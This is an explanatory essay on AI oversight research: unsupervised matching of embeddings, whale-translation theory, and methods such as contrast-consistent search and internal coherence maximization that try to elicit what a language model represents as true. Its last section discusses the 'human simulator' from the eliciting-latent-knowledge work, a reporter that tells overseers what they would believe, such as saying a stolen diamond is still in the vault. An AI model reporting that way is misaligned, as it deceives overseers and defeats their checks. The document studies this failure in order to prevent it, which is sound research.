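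A score of zero might mean that the two languages have too little structure in common, or that the program failed to find the structure they share. For Greek, the search was much of the problem, because the program found a rotation that translates 43% of the words when it had identical spellings to start from. About one run in ten also did much better on Greek, Finnish and Estonian, scoring about as well as on Turkish. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, similarly traced a score of 0% for English and Japanese to a first guess too poor for the later steps to improve. But some languages have less shared structure to find, since even with help the program translated only 28% of the Finnish words.

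Words spelled identically in both languages serve as crude labelled examples, and they were enough to make matching work for the languages where it had failed. An overseer who can supply even a few rough correspondences may benefit more from them than from a better way of comparing structures.

### Translating whales

People who write encyclopedias in English and Spanish have a lot in common, but sperm whales' messages may have neither the structure nor the subject matter of English. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines what it would take to translate them.

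The paper defines a correct translation as the one an imaginary mermaid who speaks both languages would give. The aim is to find her translator among a set of candidates. The paper assumes that the set includes her translator and, in its main analysis, that different whale messages always have different translations.

The theory uses a *prior*, a probability ρ(y) for how plausible the English text y is as something a whale might say. Translated whale messages won't necessarily resemble ordinary English text, since whales don't talk about things like smartphones. A language model could supply the prior if given a description of whales. GPT-3, for instance, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father". Given the whale messages x₁ to xₘ, the method chooses the translator f that maximises ρ(f(x₁)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ)), the combined plausibility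 of its translations. The prior must give every correct translation a nonzero probability.

Suppose one candidate translates the whales' word for "reef" as "ocean basin". "I returned from the ocean basin" sounds fine, but if the whale then describes the turtles there, the translation becomes implausible, because turtles don't live that deep. The candidate could mistranslate "turtles" as well, but that would make its translations of other messages implausible. This reasoning applies Christiano's argument about bluffing to dictionaries.

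Goldwasser and colleagues prove how well the method works in two simplified models of language. In one, every sentence states a link between two concepts, such as one animal eating another. Their example has four English sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). It also has three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, as only "sharks" does in English, so the two words match. "Eog" is then salmon, and "bennog" is herring.

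In general, suppose the whales have r concepts and English has n, and that each possible link exists with probability p. The number α measures how far the two languages agree about the links, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are the same. After m sentences, with a probability of at least 99%, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant times

log n / (α²pr) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

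The second term shrinks as we collect more sentences, but the first shrinks only if the languages agree more or each concept has more links (the average number is pr). This is why complex languages are easier to match in this theory. Some errors can remain even with unlimited data, for instance when several groups of three concepts are linked in the same way, as "left" and "right" were linked to the same things.

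These guarantees assume that links are drawn at random. Large random graphs of this kind hardly ever have symmetries, but a real language might. The constants are also large. If both languages have the same number of concepts, half of all possible links exist, and α is 1/2, the full formula requires about 255,000 concepts to guarantee an error below 10%, however many sentences we have. The true error may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

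The other model assumes only that a random fraction α of texts is nonsense in both languages, like "I died 3 times tomorrow", and assumes no structure in the whales' language. If there are |Θ| candidate translators and |T| possible whale messages, the error is at most a constant times log |Θ| / (α min(m, |T|)). For some sets of candidates, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The candidates therefore have to be simple compared with the language. If we allowed every way of pairing |T| messages with |T| translations, log |Θ| would be larger than |T| and the bound would be useless. Restricting the translator serves the same purpose as allowing only rotations when matching word vectors.

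Both theorems concern what the data can determine, but finding the answer might take an enormous amount of computation. Both also depend on the prior, which contains a great deal of knowledge about turtles, calves and everything else. That supports the commenter's view that matching the languages depends mostly on other knowledge. Relying on the prior is also a problem for an overseer who hopes to learn something surprising. If a model has discovered that turtles do live in the deep ocean, a translator that changes "basin" to "reef" will seem more plausible than the correct one.

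Goldwasser and colleagues concede that a good score doesn't prove success. Two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

### Matching one network to another

The same approach works on some representations inside neural networks. A *text embedding* is a vector that a network computes for a whole passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two networks usually give the same passage completely different vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a system that learns to translate one network's vectors into another's without training on any passage embedded by both.

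Vec2vec was trained on a million vectors from each network. The two networks had embedded different passages from the same collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. Vec2vec maps both sets of vectors into a shared space and out again. Discriminators check that the translated vectors look like real ones, as in the work on word vectors. Training also requires that a vector translated to the other network and back return to where it started, and that the similarities between passages stay about the same after translation.

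To test the system, the researchers embedded new passages with both networks. They translated one network's vector for a passage and checked whether the closest of 8,192 vectors from the other network was the one for the same passage. Guessing at random would give the right answer about once in 8,192 attempts. The table leaves out pairs of networks built on the same underlying model, because their vectors nearly always matched even without translation.

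| Material | Correct matches, worst to best pair of networks |
|---|---|
| Queries and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets (closest of 800) | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia material, with one network partly trained on images | 0–72% |

The relations between passages were essential. For one pair of networks, vec2vec matched 91% of passages. Without the requirement to preserve similarities, it matched none, even with the round-trip check in place. It also matched none with the similarity requirement but no round-trip check. Training was unstable, though, so a zero might sometimes reflect an unlucky run. In a separate test on unrelated networks, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs for their main results without explaining how they identified it. Someone who had no matching passages to test on would need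 a way to identify the best run. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) takes up the same task using linear transformations, which, like rotations, leave fewer wrong mappings to choose from.

Jha and colleagues also reconstructed emails from translated vectors alone, and a language model judged that up to 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original. This is close to what an overseer wants, but it worked only because the translation connected the unknown vectors to vectors from a second network, whose meaning the researchers could find out by embedding any text they liked.

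### Do networks converge?

Jha and colleagues were inspired by the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data, or whether they process text or images. If so, a network's concepts should come to resemble those of other networks, and perhaps ours.

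The evidence is disputed. Researchers usually give two networks the same inputs and measure how similar the resulting representations are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two reasons large networks can score too highly. First, the score that unrelated representations get by chance depends on how many numbers each representation contains. Second, researchers often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and deeper networks have more chances to produce a good match. The paper corrects for both by shuffling which representations are paired as coming from the same input and measuring the score that chance alone would give.

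After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Larger networks still agreed more than smaller ones about which inputs are close neighbours, but not about the distances between them. The critics proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that only these local neighbourhoods converge. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that correcting the best score over many layers can remove the evidence for global convergence, so the question is still open.

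Vec2vec is less exposed to this criticism, because its tests compare the rate of correct matches with a known chance rate. The claim for vec2vec is also stronger than similarity scores can support. Those scores compare representations that researchers have already paired by input, so a high score shows that a good matching exists, but not that anyone could find it without the pairs or that no other matching would fit as well.

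If two networks converge only on which concepts are neighbours, an overseer could still match them, because two large webs of neighbours may line up in only one way. But regions with the same internal pattern might be interchangeable, and she could not tell which was which without reliable distances between regions.

### Concepts without a counterpart

All the successful experiments matched words with words or passages with passages, and the texts on both sides described the same world from a human point of view. A language model's internal representations also come largely from human text, so many of them probably have human counterparts, and structure might help to find these. An overseer would still need something on the human side to match them to, with relations measured in a comparable way. When Søgaard and colleagues changed only the algorithm for one language, the method failed completely,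 and a network's activations differ from a set of English word vectors in many more ways than that.

The matches are also least reliable for rare terms. Conneau and colleagues found rare words harder to align than common ones, and vec2vec did worst on medical records, which contain specialised terms that hardly appeared in its training data. An overseer would most need matches for concepts that a model has recently worked out for itself, and these are likely to be even rarer.

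Some concepts may have no counterpart in the other language. Sperm whales find their way by sonar, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the mermaid might have to translate some of their messages as "(something about echolocation)". She may be able to do better, since, as they point out, some people blind from birth understand verbs about seeing as accurately as sighted people do. Relations to familiar concepts can convey a lot about an unfamiliar one. But when English has no word for what a whale is saying, the mermaid knows it, whereas a program that always chooses the nearest word might translate a message about sonar as one about shouting.

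## Experiments that search for truth inside language models by consistency

If an overseer could find the pattern that marks statements as true inside a network, she could put a claim to the model in English and see whether the model represents it as true. She might then not need a whole dictionary of the network's concepts. Truth is a promising target because people already know some of the rules it obeys. Since 2022, researchers have used those rules to look for the pattern. They tested their methods on questions with known answers, so they could measure how often the search succeeds and what requiring consistency with the rules contributes.

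### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, the method that Hänni's proposal extends. The search needs a list of yes-or-no questions without their answers, and access to a model's activations.

1. Turn each question into a *contrast pair*, two texts that differ only in the answer. For "Are cats mammals?", one text ends with "Yes" and the other with "No". One of the two is true and the other is false.
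2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Normalize the activations. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the easiest difference to find would be the word at the end.
4. Train a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The aim is for this value to be the probability that the text is true.

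If p⁺ is the probe's value for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its value for the "No" text, training tries to minimise the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency condition, is zero when the two values add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could satisfy it by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing one of the values toward 0. If the probe gives 0.8 and 0.3, the total penalty is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The penalty is 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and zero for 1 and 0.

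To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. This doesn't settle which end of the scale means "true", since the penalty also allows the backwards reading from the letter example. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without the correct answers, in principle, by using conjunctions.

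They tested the method on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation across different prompt wordings. It leaves out T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Asking the model, adjusted to give each answer half the time | 67.2 | 6.1 |
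| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 83.7 | 2.4 |

A gain of four points is modest, but the method used only the model's activations, apart from the correct answers needed to decide which end of the scale meant "true". It also did well in a test closer to the problem an overseer faces, in which Burns and colleagues began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions to encourage more wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly. The probe's accuracy on the same model was 83.8%, compared with 82.1% before.

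Burns and colleagues explained the success by arguing that truth has to satisfy consistency properties that few other features in a model are likely to satisfy. If that were right, a single rule about negation would come close to identifying truth.

### A probe for odd numbers

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the condition perfectly. For example, a probe could do so by answering "yes" to odd-numbered questions and "no" to even-numbered ones.

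| Number | Question | Correct answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are cats mammals? | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Is Paris in France? | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Do salmon have fur? | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe gets two of the four questions wrong and has no penalty. Any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others also gives a probe with no penalty, with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then 1 − p⁻ is also h, so the consistency term is (h − h)² = 0. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence term is 0 too. Burns and colleagues typically trained on 600 questions from a dataset. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to answer that many yes-or-no questions, and each of them has a probe with no penalty. The negation rule left the same kind of freedom in the letter example.

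Real probes never reach exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes with intermediate values. For each question where the probe's answer differs from the feature we want, we replace both of its values by 1 minus themselves. For example, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The consistency term changes from (0.8 − 0.7)² to (0.2 − 0.3)², which is equal. The confidence term also stays the same if we use Farquhar and colleagues' corrected version. The original rewards values near 0 but not values near 1, so they use whichever of the two values is closer to either end. We can therefore turn any probe into one for any feature, with the same penalty.

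Both theorems allow the probe to be any function, whereas contrast-consistent search allows only linear ones. This restriction matters a lot on new questions, because a weighted sum of the activations cannot depend on a question's number unless the activations contain that number, and it doesn't appear in the text. The restriction matters less on the training questions, because a linear probe can usually memorise any assignment of "yes" and "no" to them if the activations have more than twice as many dimensions as there are questions.

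A linear probe cannot, however, answer "yes" to every training question. After normalization, the "Yes" and "No" activations each average zero. The probe's weighted sums therefore have the same average in both groups and cannot be higher for the "Yes" text in every pair. This restriction is convenient when half the answers are "yes", as in the datasets Burns and colleagues used, but it rules out the correct probe when every answer is "yes".

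Requiring the probe to be linear therefore does roughly what Hänni hoped, by limiting the search to features that are easy to read from the network. But truth may be only one of many such features, all of which satisfy the negation rule equally well. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their theorems don't show which one training will find. That depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and they know of no good argument that these make training more likely to find truth.

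### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the questions to find out what the search picks in practice. Their main experiments used positive and negative film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. For each test, they trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values. They also tried two standard methods that have no consistency term, applying both to the difference between the two activations in each pair. *Principal component analysis*, or PCA, finds the direction in which data vary most, and k-means sorts data into clusters.

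In the first experiment, the researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the others. PCA, k-means and the contrast-consistent probes had all classified the original reviews well, but with the extra words their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the random word, and many of the contrast-consistent probes did so with 100% accuracy. Both texts in a pair ended with the same word, so the probes must have responded to how the word combined with the answer before it.

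The second distraction was more realistic. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and said whether she thought the review was positive or negative. Her opinion was chosen at random, but the methods predicted it instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough with Chinchilla, while a model trained to follow instructions needed several repetitions for a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the answer at the end matched the word after "Alice thinks", rather than a representation of Alice's beliefs.

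In another version, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. Instead, the prompt described her as disliking capitalism and therefore naming the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, although they classified other topics well. PCA and k-means usually gave the correct topic, so in this experiment the method with the consistency condition was easier to mislead than the two without it.

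The researchers also changed the wording of the prompt, without adding anything new for the methods to discover, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The methods did poorly on Chinchilla with an ordinary prompt. They did better, on the same facts, when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths, whether or not it also attributed the answers to a careful professor. An overseer would need correct answers to know which wording gives the highest accuracy.

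A probe trained on correct answers worked well throughout these experiments, so the information was still in the activations. The other methods missed it because another feature was more prominent. Later papers call this prominence *salience*, which roughly means how easily an unsupervised method can find a feature in a model's activations or predictions.

On a dataset about topics, PCA and k-means still found the right answer despite the words "banana" and "shed", and these words had less effect on the model trained to follow instructions. The experiments nevertheless show that the search can select a feature that satisfies the consistency condition but has nothing to do with truth.

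Farquhar and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search and PCA gave the same individual answers more often than two unrelated methods with the same accuracy would. They cite a calculation by Scott Emmons that PCA was about 97–98% as effective as contrast-consistent search in the original experiments. The consistency term therefore contributed very little to those results. Negation still helped, because researchers used it to build the contrast pairs. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's removes much of what the two texts share, such as the subject of the question, and leaves what depends on the answer.

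In a more basic test in 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann applied probes trained on statements labelled true or false to negated sentences. A probe for truth should give opposite answers for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but the probes often failed to generalize this way. A probe trained without the word "not" might have learned only to associate "Paris" with "France". According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also found that contrast-consistent search sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency properties alone cannot guarantee finding truth. Negation is therefore useful for rejecting probes, but passing the test is weak evidence that a probe detects truth.

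### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, obtained much better results by adding a second condition. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, uses a model's predictions instead of a probe on its activations. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, and the researchers then train the model on those labels or show them to it as examples. The score for a set of labels is

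α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α is a number that sets how much each part counts.

*Mutual predictability* is the sum, over all examples, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an example's label when shown all the other examples with their labels. The total is high if the labels seem to follow one rule that the model can recognise. Simple checks identify contradictions, for instance that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be right.

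Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements. The first says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second says the reverse. The third says that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth says the reverse. There are 16 ways to label them true or false, and 4 remain if the two statements in each pair must get opposite labels. Two of these mix standards, for example by marking both honesty and cheating on tests as more harmless, which makes the labels harder to predict from one another. The other two apply one standard throughout, but one of them marks lying and cheating as more harmless. To reject it, the method relies on what the model has already learned about the word "harmless".

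Trying every labelling of thousands of examples would take far too long. The search instead starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it can recover from a bad start.

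The table compares the results of contrast-consistent search with those of training on labels from outside the model. The labels were correct except in the third row, where they came from paid annotators.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
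| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The models are much better than people at the last task. Five human annotators produced labels that never contradicted one another but were only 60% accurate on the test questions. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about the same overall as an assistant trained on Anthropic's own human labels, but did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

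They then removed the consistency checks. On TruthfulQA, the results became only moderately worse. On the comparison of replies, the search almost always collapsed into giving every statement the same label, because identical labels are very easy to predict. The best runs were often as good without the checks, but more runs failed. Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability was the most important part, and that it probably enforces subtler kinds of consistency that nobody could write down as rules.

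They also designed a task that the method should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only the preferred one contained the word "sun". The instructions didn't mention this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. The preference was perfectly consistent, so the rule "prefer the poem that mentions the sun" would make every label easy to predict from the others. But nothing steered the search toward that rule, because the model's concept of a good poem has little to do with the sun.

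### What the consistency checks add

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested the method's ingredients separately, without any direct search for mutual predictability, and reached a different view. They first measured how much a model improves when its prompt contains many correctly labelled examples, and then how much of that improvement they could get without correct labels.

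Examples with random labels produced 53–93% of the gain, depending on the task. On the comparison of replies, prompting with a single randomly labeled example came within one percentage point of prompting with correctly labeled ones. Random labels contain no information about the truth, so the gain they produce must come from what the model already knows. The examples show the model what kind of question to answer and in what format.

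The next most useful ingredients were *bootstrapping*, which means using the model's answers from one round as examples for the next, and enforcing consistency. Together they recovered 83–100% of the improvement. For the maths problems and the comparison of replies, it was nearly enough to make the model's first answers consistent and train on them. Another researcher, who was replicating the original method, *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, agreed in the comments on a forum post about it that consistency seemed to be a much larger factor.

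A simple check can help so much here because it forces a choice between contradictory statements. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "Reply A is better than reply B" and 0.7 to "Reply B is better than reply A". If it judges the statements separately, it marks both as true and is certain to get one wrong. With the check, the method marks only the statement with the higher probability as true. This removes a general tendency to say "true", but the choice of A over B still comes from the model. If the model preferred the worse reply, the same check would produce two wrong labels instead of one.

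The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. Bootstrapping also makes each label depend on the others, so it may indirectly increase mutual predictability, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out. Both groups also found that the consistency checks can prevent bad solutions, and in both cases the rest of the result came from the model's own predictions.

On TruthfulQA, however, the consistency check revealed part of the answer. Each question comes with several suggested answers, and the check required any two of them to get the same label if they were both true or both false, and different labels otherwise. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the largest European city that is not a seat of national government. The suggested answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the check required all four to get the same label. A model that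 correctly labels London false can then label the other three correctly without any information about them. An overseer couldn't apply this check, because it depends on the answers she is looking for. The accuracy of 90.9% on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence for what ordinary consistency checks can do.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original results with the published code. On the comparison of replies, accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but finding the peak requires correct labels. The simpler methods had a limit too. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, accuracy from training on correct labels rose by around ten points, while most of the methods without labels didn't improve. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large amounts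 of correct data teach the model something new, whereas methods without labels can only draw out what it has already learned.

### When something else is easier to find

All the tasks so far, apart from the poems, involved something the models had learned well and could easily pick out. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied cases where this does not hold in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared contrast-consistent search, PCA, bootstrapping and several combinations, using versions of Llama 3.1, a family of models from 2024.

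In one test, each maths problem had a correct and an incorrect solution, and the researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of the two at random. When the feature was a statement that a character agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. This fits the idea that the methods pick out whichever feature is most salient, since a person's agreement is probably more salient to a language model than an exclamation mark.

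Another test used political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for whether they were factually correct and which side they favoured. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method gave answers closer to the political labels. When it asked about factual correctness, nearly all of them still did, and the only exceptions were some methods that combined many PCA directions. An overseer who trusted one of the other methods to identify true statements would unknowingly learn which party would make them.

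Explaining a result by a feature's salience can be circular, because researchers often call a feature salient after a method has found it. The explanation is more convincing when they have another reason to expect the result. For example, Wen and colleagues designed the poem task to make the method fail, and PCA independently measures how much the activations vary with a feature.

Canavan and colleagues also changed the proportion of true statements. Contrast-consistent search and PCA did much worse when every maths solution in the training set was correct, as expected from how normalization works. But they did about as well as usual, or better, when every solution was incorrect. They should have failed there too by the same reasoning, so normalization can't be the whole explanation.

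Unbalanced data would be common in practice, since an overseer looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to learn from. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no method trained on them scored above 0.75. The score is the probability of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on unrelated, easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on the larger Llama model. This is some evidence for generalization, the other half of Christiano's scheme, though the same approach scored only 0.67 on the smaller model.

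A third kind of test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. The methods often assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the maths. The confidence term in contrast-consistent search directly encourages this, because it penalises a probe for outputting a probability of 0.5 even when that would be the best answer.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining the search for consistency with labelled easy examples, and also tried combining many different probes. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The experiments don't rule out Christiano's proposal, because they didn't test richer consistency properties than these methods already used. But they do show that a method can succeed on standard benchmarks and then fail without warning on questions whose answers nobody can check.

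### Where the information comes from

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why a model can improve without outside labels. They treat coherence as a matter of degree and define it as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a set of answers taken together. On their account, internal coherence maximization, bootstrapping and debate all search, exactly or approximately, for sets of answers with high coherence. The information that makes the answers accurate is already in the model from its original training on text.

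One example in the paper shows how this differs from choosing the most likely answer to each question. Suppose a model predicts which sauce someone uses on burgers and on chips. It gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both, and 0.175 to mustard on burgers with ketchup on chips. The method chooses mayonnaise on both because it is the most probable combination. But on the individual questions, mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips each have a probability of 0.35, compared with 0.3 for mayonnaise. Coherence and accuracy are therefore different goals, because even if the model's probabilities are right, the most coherent pair of answers will be wrong slightly more often on each question than the other pair.

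Qiu and colleagues prove that the search can help a model generalize, but the guarantee needs some labelled examples. If P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to the full set of correct answers, and N is the number of labelled examples, then with 99% confidence the accuracy is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂ 100) / N), where G = −2 log₂ P + log₂ e.

Suppose P is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the probability a model would assign to 100 correct answers if it chose each by coin toss. The formula would then require more than 41,000 labelled examples to guarantee 90% accuracy. Real performance may be far better, but the guarantee improves with more labels or with a model that already assigns a high probability to the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when the search will succeed without any labels.

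This fits what researchers found when they tested the parts of each method separately. In contrast-consistent search, negation helped build pairs of texts that differ in truth, but the consistency term added almost nothing to what PCA could do without it. Consistency did more in internal coherence maximization, where it stopped the search from giving everything the same label and corrected a model's excessive tendency to agree. Both methods found truth because it was already prominent in what the model had learned, and they failed when researchers made something else more prominent.

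That is a problem for overseers who hope to discover what people don't know. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that some human beliefs are wrong but still consistent and salient. A model trained on human text has to represent those beliefs to predict what people write. If it also represents that they are wrong, both the popular answers and the corrected ones can pass the consistency checks, and the popular ones may be easier to find.

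## Coherent answers that do not report what the model represents

Popular mistakes are one kind of wrong answer that could pass an overseer's checks. A reporter might also learn a general rule for producing such answers, by working out what the overseer would believe in each case and answering accordingly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, called such a reporter a *human simulator* and looked for a training method that would reliably produce an honest reporter instead. In the French experiment, Christiano had guessed what a model would probably learn. Here, he and his co-authors rejected a method as soon as they could describe a plausible model for which it would fail.

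### Two ways to answer a question about a diamond

The vault in the permutation argument comes from this work. The AI system that guards the diamond searches through sequences of actions and carries out one for which the predictor forecasts camera video that looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the forecast video. They cannot tell a video of a safe diamond from a video of a screen showing one.

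The predictor can forecast the second video only if it has somehow inferred that the screen will be there, and Christiano and colleagues wanted the reporter to reveal this. But people can grade the reporter's answers, and so train it, only in simple cases, such as when a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious.

Christiano and colleagues compared the reporters that might result by assuming that the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*. This is a network of variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room, with rules for how likely each variable's values are given the variables that influence it. Anyone who observes some of the variables can calculate probabilities for the rest. Real models are probably much messier, but a method that works for every model has to work for a Bayes net too.

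The *direct translator* converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks which value they match. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to calculate what a person who saw them would conclude.

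The table shows how each reporter answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A robber falls through a trapdoor | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A robber carries the diamond off in plain view | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A robber puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond | the diamond | no | yes |

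If the training examples resemble only the first three cases, both reporters get perfect scores. If they also include cases like the fourth that people have mislabelled, training favours the human simulator because the simulator copies those mistakes.

### Why stricter checks accept both

Suppose the overseers ask about three statements in the fourth case: "The diamond is in the vault", "The camera shows the room as it is", and "Someone has taken the diamond." The direct translator marks them false, false and true, while the human simulator marks them true, true and false. Both sets of answers describe possible situations, so both pass every logical check, even on longer sentences built from these three. The human simulator's answers are also plausible, since they match what the overseers already think. Someone deceived by the screen still draws sensible conclusions, because she sees a diamond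 and has no reason to doubt the camera.

People contradict themselves, especially when asked the same thing in two ways. A simulator that copied a person exactly would repeat her contradictions, which might let overseers detect it. But if training penalises contradictions, it will favour a simulator of someone more careful. In a Bayes net, a single probability distribution covers all the variables, so a reporter that calculates exactly with the human's net is probabilistically coherent by definition, though it can still be wrong about the diamond.

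Christiano and colleagues encountered this idealised simulator when they tried to improve the training data. They imagined one person operating the vault and trying to fool another. The operator might exploit one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, while the observer thinks of only three others and concludes that nobody has tampered with it. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that simulates this observer will get some of them wrong. But a reporter that simulates a tireless observer could check all hundred weaknesses and get every label right. It would fail only when the tampering depends on something missing from the human's understanding of the world, such as an unfamiliar physical effect in the camera's transistors.

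AI assistants could teach people about transistors, which would leave fewer ways to deceive them. However, the reporter could then simulate the better-informed people. That strategy would fail only if the assistants taught people everything relevant that the predictor had learned. Christiano and colleagues thought such teaching might take far more computation than training the predictor, because a network can learn to make good forecasts without anyone being able to explain how.

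### Whether the human simulator means something else

We can make all of the human simulator's answers true by changing what its words mean. Suppose this reporter's output "The diamond is in the vault" means that a person watching the video would think the diamond is there. Its answer in the fourth case is then correct. This reinterpretation is more harmful than the one that replaced diamonds with eggs, because that one still gave the diamond's owner the right answers about a theft. If she relies on the human simulator, she will think she still has the diamond after a robber has taken it.

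Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor's states have content that a reporter can get right or wrong. They counted an answer as a failure only if the question was about something straightforward, the model understood it, and the model had the information to recognise that the answer was wrong. They had no formal definition of knowledge, but they listed several signs of it. One is that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably varies with the diamond's location and this improves the predictor's forecasts.

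The vault example doesn't support Putnam's or Searle's doubts about whether internal states have definite meanings, because the human simulator can misreport what the predictor's states mean only if they mean something in particular. But an overseer who uses the simulator's answers to label the predictor's activations may get their meaning wrong. She may write "diamond in the vault" next to the pattern for a certain camera image.

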